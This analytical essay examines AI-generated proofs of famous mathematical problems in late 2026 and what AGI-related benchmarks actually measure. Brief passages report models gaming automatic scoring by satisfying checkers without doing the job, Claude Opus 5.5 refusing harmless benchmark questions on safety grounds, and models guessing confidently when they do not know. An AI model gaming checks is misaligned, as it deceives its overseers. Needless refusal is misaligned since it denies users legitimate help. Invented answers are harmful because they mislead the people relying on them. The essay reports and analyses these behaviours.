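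Alpöge first said that he hadn't published a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted three days later that this figure was a "joke". The real length was about 60,000 pages, which would take four years to read at 40 pages a day. Alpöge said he had deliberately let the proof grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

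He was right about that. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's team checked it the next day with six programs, all of which accepted it.

### Other proofs from autumn 2026

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Terence Tao, 2026) describes two further results that came out with Alpöge's. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Both results show that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in a finite time. For the Euler equations, which ignore friction, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof with heavy AI assistance. For the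 Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to generate a proof along a route that experts had expected to work. The proof starts with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution is nearby.

People had a much smaller part in OpenAI's October release. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the release covers 372 open problems and that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of computation each. OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann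 proof did not come from the standard procedure.

The release also includes a proof about polynomial equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved the same for fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, which the model's proof doesn't require.

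In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs in theoretical computer science on the same day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that both prove that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different, a question that resembles P versus NP. Both had Lean proofs, but according to Anthropic's paper, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims. The Riemann proof didn't have this weakness, because people had written its formal statement in advance.

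### Average work and recombination

AI has contributed a central idea to a proof that had eluded people for 167 years and has solved hundreds of open problems, most of them from one prompt. A model that could only return the average of what people had already written could not have done this. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) recounts that in September 2024, Tao compared working with an earlier OpenAI model on hard problems to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. Two years later, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for the quasi-Riemann proof, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

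The results also show a flaw in Cropley's formula for creativity. A valid proof does what a proof should, so its effectiveness is one. Under his rule that novelty equals one minus effectiveness, its novelty is zero, and so is its creativity, even if it is the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

There is some evidence for the objection that the models merely recombine existing ideas. The quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues cite a commentator who sums up its originality as "nothing much". But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined that anyone would prove such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis.

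Human mathematicians recombine ideas too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that mathematicians keep reusing a few tricks. His own is to replace a curved space with a related object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used that trick on two problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Another AI proof answers a question that Henry Yuen left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that the proof starts where his paper stopped but gets past the limits of his strategy. He had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and it hadn't made much progress.

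Work that recombines existing ideas therefore need not be mediocre. There are a huge number of possible combinations, and much of what mathematicians admire in one another is the ability to find one of the few that solve a famous problem.

### Marcus on the expert, the checker and Deep Blue

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI much closer. His main reason is that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over months. Marcus thinks current AI could not have succeeded without him.

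Alpöge's letter supports this description of how they worked. It is harder to know whether Claude needed him, because nobody has published a comparable attempt without an expert. The October release shows that expert guidance isn't necessary for open problems in general. VentureBeat also mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with AI on her laptop. So an expert may have been essential for the hardest problem, but expert guidance can't explain the other results.

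Marcus adds that if AGI had arrived, no human would have needed to guide the process. This standard is too strict, because mathematicians with general intelligence work together all the time, and Alpöge had not proved the hypothesis without Claude. A better version of the objection would be that Claude can't reliably choose a promising line of research by itself, since a system that needs someone else's plan would fall short of most definitions of AGI.

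He next argues that Lean and Mathlib have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built Mathlib, which has more than two million lines. Lean can also flag a wrong step before a model builds on it. But a checker can only reject bad steps, and something else has to propose good ones. If a proof has 50 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are $10^{50}$ possible proofs, far too many to check one by one. Checking steps in Lean can't explain where the suggestion to use a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts came from.

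Not all the proofs depended on Lean for their validity. Only 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean proof, and about 216 did not. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even if all 17 were among those 216, they would make up about 8% of them. People will probably find more errors as they read the papers, and Aaronson noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, while none with certificates had. Lean makes results more reliable, but the model could often write a sound argument in ordinary mathematical prose.

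Finally, Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calls that victory "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that didn't generalize to much else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI's model solved problems across most broad areas of mathematics. VentureBeat reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, has also worked on physics problems. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had trained Claude specially for proofs. Tao says that Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

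Buckmaster made the same comparison in September but meant almost the opposite. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him as calling OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", then ask whether AI might "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess. Marcus is thinking of how little else the chess computer could do, whereas Buckmaster's remark brings to mind how quickly machines surpassed human players.

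Marcus was less certain in October, when he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI's new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or could be just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that doesn't generalize. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training or procedure. The complaint was fair, since Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

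### Yudkowsky on anything that can be tested

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, draws a much broader conclusion. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon make material that is.

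He also thinks the Riemann proof is stronger evidence than earlier successes. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, rather than choosing it after seeing what AI could do. Until November, a sceptic could suggest that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

Despite their tone, Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI improves fastest where somebody can verify the results. They disagree about how much other work is like mathematics in this respect. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the hypothesis won't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. The tax return is easier to verify, because an expert or a program can check much of it against the rules, while nobody can say for certain whether a different negotiator would have got better terms.

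The time and resources a test requires matter as much as whether one exists. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn a skill. If a computer can check each attempt in a minute, one machine can check them all in a week. If each attempt is a new drug that needs a trial with 1,000 patients, the trials need ten million patients. Drug trials are tests in Yudkowsky's sense, but reinforcement learning can't use them the way it uses Lean. AI research lies in between. Developers can measure whether a change to a small model improves it, though testing the largest models takes far more time and computing power. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore most plausible for software and parts of AI research, and much less so for medicine.

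### A valid proof that people cannot read

Marcus also called the Riemann proof "hardly elegant". He relied on the joke figure of 250,000 pages, but a 60,000-page proof isn't elegant either. Tao ranked the three November results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Euler proof first because people could read it, the Navier–Stokes proof second because it was technically readable but still needed proper writing, and the Riemann proof last because it existed only as code.

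Many mathematicians see a proof mainly as a way to understand why something is true. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) writes that proofs have served as a proxy for human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. He wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for new proofs. In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and should at least say which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She thinks OpenAI's October papers fail to meet that duty.

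An unreadable proof may even do harm. In early September, before the Navier–Stokes results, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem had little practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He thought its value lay in what people would learn by solving it, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". A few days later, Tao (2026) praised a related result by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Their arguments had significant AI input, and they had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. Buckmaster had explained the key ideas by phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

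A Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is right, or that anyone has verified it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof and the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result do not correspond.

### Whether explanation improves as validity does

A formal proof can get shorter very quickly. The Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Length is easy to measure, and Lean can confirm after each cut that the proof still works. But a short proof isn't necessarily clear. Sernau and his colleagues released two versions, and the one they call readable has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

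Formal proofs are usually longer than ordinary ones because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). A journal page might correspond to several pages of Lean, so a Lean proof's line count greatly exaggerates how much a person would have to read.

Progress on explanation has been slower. Rubinstein used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write a guide to the proof, covering only the zeta function. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates that it proves. It then reduces the inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. That is useful work for two days, and Rubinstein calls it a draft. At that stage, though, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but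 hadn't yet helped anyone produce a complete, readable account of why it is true.

The way developers train models probably explains part of the difference. If a checker gives every valid proof a reward of 1, a clear proof of 50 pages and a tangled one of 60,000 earn the same. Developers could subtract a penalty for length, so that a valid proof of length $L$ earns

$$r = 1 - \lambda L$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much length matters. This would favour shorter proofs, but it would also favour leaving out the examples and motivation that help people follow an argument.

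AI proofs aren't always hard to learn from. Mathematicians learned from an earlier one because they could see the idea in it and reuse it. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result.

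### From checkable to uncheckable work

Mathematical research includes many tasks that Lean can't check, so it offers some evidence on whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. One such task is explaining a proof, and the autumn's papers suggest that AI has improved much less at this than at proving. Another is choosing a strategy, since Lean can't assess an idea such as a chain of theta lifts until somebody has turned it into a proof. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude made many good suggestions of this kind, so it has some judgment about unfinished ideas. But Alpöge was there to recognize the good ones, and he doesn't say in his letter how many bad ones he discarded.

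Models can also find mistakes in arguments that no checker has processed. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, tried to prove the same hypothesis. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil wrote that several people had used different AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. Criticizing hundreds of pages of dense prose is more like a lawyer's or an editor's work than writing Lean is. But we can't judge how well the models did without also knowing how many false alarms they raised.

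VentureBeat describes two physics projects that used GPT-6 Astra. In the first, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the theory of known particles and most of their forces, on a grid of points. Astra led the detailed proof work, some of it in Lean. Craig calls the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". In the second, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens to develop a quantum theory of gravity. The theory is supposed to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Physicists still dispute it. A theory can pass both of those tests and still be wrong about nature, and Lean can't check a theory against experiment.

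All these tasks are technical, so success at them is weak evidence that a model can negotiate or write fiction well. A more direct test would train one of two copies of the same model on proofs, then have experts compare the two copies' contracts, essays and stories without knowing which copy wrote each piece. Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models because the companies keep them private.

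Developers can also try to make uncheckable work more checkable by writing down what good work looks like. They give a model a list of criteria, often called a rubric, and a second model judges whether each answer meets them. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Huiberts's demands would easily convert into such a list. Suppose an explanation of a proof earns three points for stating the main idea, two for separating new steps from known ones, two for crediting earlier work and one for defining its terms. An explanation that does everything except credit earlier work scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Unlike a proof checker, such a list gives partial credit, so a model can learn even when all its attempts are imperfect.

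A model can meet every criterion on the list without helping the reader. For example, "The main idea is to chain theta lifts" states the main idea but would mean nothing to most mathematicians. Changing the criterion to "explains the main idea clearly" brings back the original problem, because the judge then has to know what is clear to a person. The list also leaves out whatever the experts who wrote it couldn't put into words, which in fiction may be most of what matters.

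Developers could test a proof's explanation better with students than with a list, by checking whether those who read it can then solve a related problem. If 50% of them succeed, compared with 20% of similar students who didn't read it, the readers learned something from it. Training on thousands of such tests would be slow and expensive with real students. Using weaker models as the students would be much cheaper, but a model might then learn to write explanations that help other models and confuse people.

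## What the benchmarks cited on each side measure

A famous proof shows what a model can do at its best on one chosen problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models, so it can also show how often a model succeeds and how quickly newer models improve. People who deny that AI has a ceiling and people who doubt that AGI is near cite different benchmarks. Both mostly quote the scores correctly, but the tests differ in what they count as success.

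### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of the chart "reposted to death on X", usually to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical long one is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled contractors take to finish it, and software usually decides whether the model has succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time $t$. The curve has roughly this form:

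$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's horizon for GPT-5, released in 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that $b$ is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Even the 80% figure depends on the choice of curve. For recent models, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% figure and cut the 50% figure by up to 35%.

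A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

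The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the tasks then available. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation tried changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

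Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since the end of 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

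### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. One example, given in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Each question is multiple choice or has a single short answer, so software can mark it against a key.

Leading models scored below 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam* when it came out in January 2025. By May 2026 the best score was 46.4%, for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Scale AI figures cited in Wikipedia's article on the test. These scores predate GPT-6. The Gemini preview's calibration error was 51%, which roughly means that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 51 percentage points. It answered far more questions about obscure facts correctly than earlier models had, but its stated confidence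 was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Even an expert who answers every question correctly may not get a perfect score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the physics questions, which found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Anyone who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84% on them.

The way the organizers selected questions probably made this problem worse. They tested each question on leading models and rejected it if an AI got it right (University of Sydney, 2026). But when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question stays in. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 70% of the other 95. The filter would keep about 28 sound questions and all five bad ones, so the share of bad questions would triple to 15%. Human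 reviewers can remove some of these, but they have to know the subject better than the person who wrote the question.

### Forecasting contests

Nobody can mark a forecast on the day it is made. The forecasting site Metaculus asks people and AI systems for the probability of events such as an election result or a change in interest rates, then scores them once the outcome is known. It uses logarithmic scores. If one forecaster gave 60% to something that happened and another gave 50%, the first leads by

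$$100 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 18\ \text{points}$$

In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points a question. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). A forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happened would lead one who gave 59.8% by about that much. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

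These forecasting results count against the view that AI does well only where a program can check each step. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, much as an analyst does. But most of the questions have definite answers that are known within months, so they test judgment about well-defined events. They don't test other kinds of judgment, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

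### Puzzles meant to be new

Sceptics have long preferred the ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, because knowledge gained in training should help little with them. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if the whole grid is correct.

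For years, language models scored close to zero on the first version of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's o3 then reached 87.5% in December 2024, using a great deal of computation. Models did badly again on ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results announced on December 4, 2026, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

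ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to find both by experimenting. A system scores better if it needs fewer actions. At launch, the organizers reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the organizers' standard software, at a cost of $26,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the same kind of software.

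Constantin (2026) drew a strong conclusion from the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, under the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. In July, OpenAI had traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes but not all its earlier reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress old material to save space. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

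Letting a model remember why it made its last move seems fair, since human players remember this too. The harness also can't fully explain the 99.9% score, because GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models even without it. But that score measures the model and the harness together, so someone who uses the model without the harness shouldn't expect the same result.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test than puzzles of whether AI can do people's jobs. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in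 *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects. Sceptics still quote that figure, but it describes the agents of more than a year ago.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GDPval, a test on which AI models do much better. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how experienced professionals from 44 occupations supply tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's version with a human one without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at first, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9%. It gave no result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out, although GDPval is the test closest to the definition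 of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

In autumn 2025, AI agents were roughly level with professionals on one test of paid work and almost useless on the other. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and the instructions include everything the worker needs. A freelance project in the other test may need dozens of matching files in several formats, and one corrupted video can make the whole delivery unacceptable. The scoring also differs. GDPval records which of two pieces of work is better, so a narrow loss counts the same as a loss caused by a disastrous error.

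More recent tests also give mixed results. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. One organization's research and writing is a narrow sample, but the tasks were not designed for a benchmark.

Results also depend on which jobs a test includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks cover fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on these tasks but did badly in software engineering. This selection makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but it is less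 suitable for deciding whether AI can do most economically valuable work, much of which is in the industries they left out.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A worker who says "I don't know" is often more useful than one who invents an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions, those it didn't get right, on which it guessed:

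$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{refusals to guess}}$$

When the test came out in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers but had a rate of 88%. A year later, rates varied widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

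These figures measure how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the correct one, though people often misread them as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model knows 900 of 1,000 answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving 59 false answers. Another knows only 500 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest, giving 55. Their rates are very different, but a user would get about as many false answers from each.

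The range of results matters more to the dispute about limits than any one score. Google reduced the rate of confident invention from 88% to 4% in a year while still building language models, which it couldn't have done if such invention were an unavoidable result of predicting likely words, as some critics believe. A low rate can mean that a model answers fewer questions, however, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

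### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google researchers designed Humanity's First Exam to test how reliably models handle tasks that most people find simple. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same kind of task. As Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, explain, each model answered every question six times. Their single-try score is the ordinary average. Their strictest score is the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model is right five times out of six on one version, the chance that four answers drawn from those six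 are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{5}{15} \approx 33\%$$

One slip in six therefore costs two-thirds of the credit for that version.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. The last column of the table shows what a model's strict score would be if every question were equally hard for it and its errors were independent.

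| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The real scores are much higher because a model's errors cluster on certain questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version, though they rarely failed the other three. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

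Claude Opus 5.5 failed a few harmless questions because it refused to answer them on safety grounds. Counting refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise its strict score to 67.4%.

These results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people without calculators or other tools tried one question from each family, and their accuracy was 90.8%, lower than that of the top models. Even this flatters them, since Kelly and colleagues had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that, human accuracy was 80.3%. Nobody tested people on the strict measure, but if their errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be

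$$0.908^{16} \approx 21\%$$

Real people would probably do better than this, because someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again.

The exam is better evidence that models and people find different things hard. People were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and procedural tasks, and models were the other way round. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle when the researchers had changed its key detail.

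More reasoning helps with only some of these failures. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and procedural tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. This fits LeCun's complaint that language models are weakest at dealing with the physical world. But the weakness is shrinking quickly. The strict score for all tasks rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

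### From one step to fifty

Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Suppose that an agent has to complete 50 steps to book a complicated trip, and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

Sceptics use this kind of calculation to argue that a model can look nearly perfect on a benchmark and still be useless as an employee. The calculation relies on two assumptions, and changing either can greatly alter the result.

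The first is independence. If the agent's errors all fall on certain trips, for instance because it can't read one airline's seating chart, it could finish 98% of trips perfectly and fail the other 2% completely, while its accuracy per step stayed close to 98%. The clustered errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that real systems fall somewhere between fully independent and fully clustered errors. Clustered errors are easier to work around than random ones, because a user who knows which jobs a model always fails can give those jobs to someone else.

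The second assumption is that mistakes are final. An agent that sees the wrong date on a booking page can go back and change it. If it finds and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, the chance of success becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.02\,(1-c)\right)^{50}$$

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repeating each step three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance to about 94%, if the errors were independent. Voting wouldn't fix a step that the model gets wrong every time, or undo a payment that the agent has already sent. Long tasks are therefore easiest to automate when mistakes are visible and reversible, as they usually are in programming. This may be one reason METR's software horizons have grown so fast.

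### Leaked questions and training to the test

Benchmark questions often end up on the web, where developers collect training data. A model that has seen the answers could recall them without being able to work them out, so its score means little.

This objection applies strongly to public tests but only weakly to several of the tests described here. METR publishes only about 15% of its tasks, and models typically do about as well on the private ones as on the public ones. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Forecasting questions are the safest, because the answers don't exist when the model makes its forecast, as long as the model can't change that forecast later.

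The wrong official answers in Humanity's Last Exam could help detect leaks, because a model that reasons correctly should reach different answers. If a model gave the official answer to most of the 16 faulty physics questions, it would probably have been exposed to the answer key.

Training to the test is harder to detect, because a developer can do it without ever seeing the questions. A company might train a model on thousands of small games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and the model would improve at that kind of game, perhaps without getting any better at learning other unfamiliar things. The winners of the ARC-AGI-2 contest designed their systems specifically for its puzzles, so the 91.25% score shows that software can solve those puzzles, but not that the same software could do anything else.

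Practising for a test can improve the underlying skill as well as the score, as when a medical student who works through many cases before an exam becomes a better doctor. For an AI system, the evidence of this would be improvement on tasks that its developer didn't have in mind. GPT-6.2 Astra, unlike the contest systems, is a general product that leads or nearly leads several unrelated tests, so narrow preparation for any one of them can't explain its results as a whole.

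### Tasks that software can score

Researchers prefer tasks with clear answers because they can mark thousands of them quickly. Developers prefer them too, because reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked automatically. Benchmarks may therefore concentrate on the work at which AI is improving fastest. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check might not show the same acceleration.

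METR's own evidence supports the objection. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software ran a fixed set of tests. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organized that no team would accept it. Models can also cheat automatic scoring by satisfying the checker without doing the job. METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that made this too easy, and its staff inspect suspicious runs by hand.

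The type of task can matter even more than the scoring. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a five-hour software horizon would correspond to a horizon of three to eight minutes for operating a computer this way.

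The November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI and grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' test designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded the arguments worse than people did. But the test designs had improved since a year earlier, when METR rated them "clearly below the bar". It now rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

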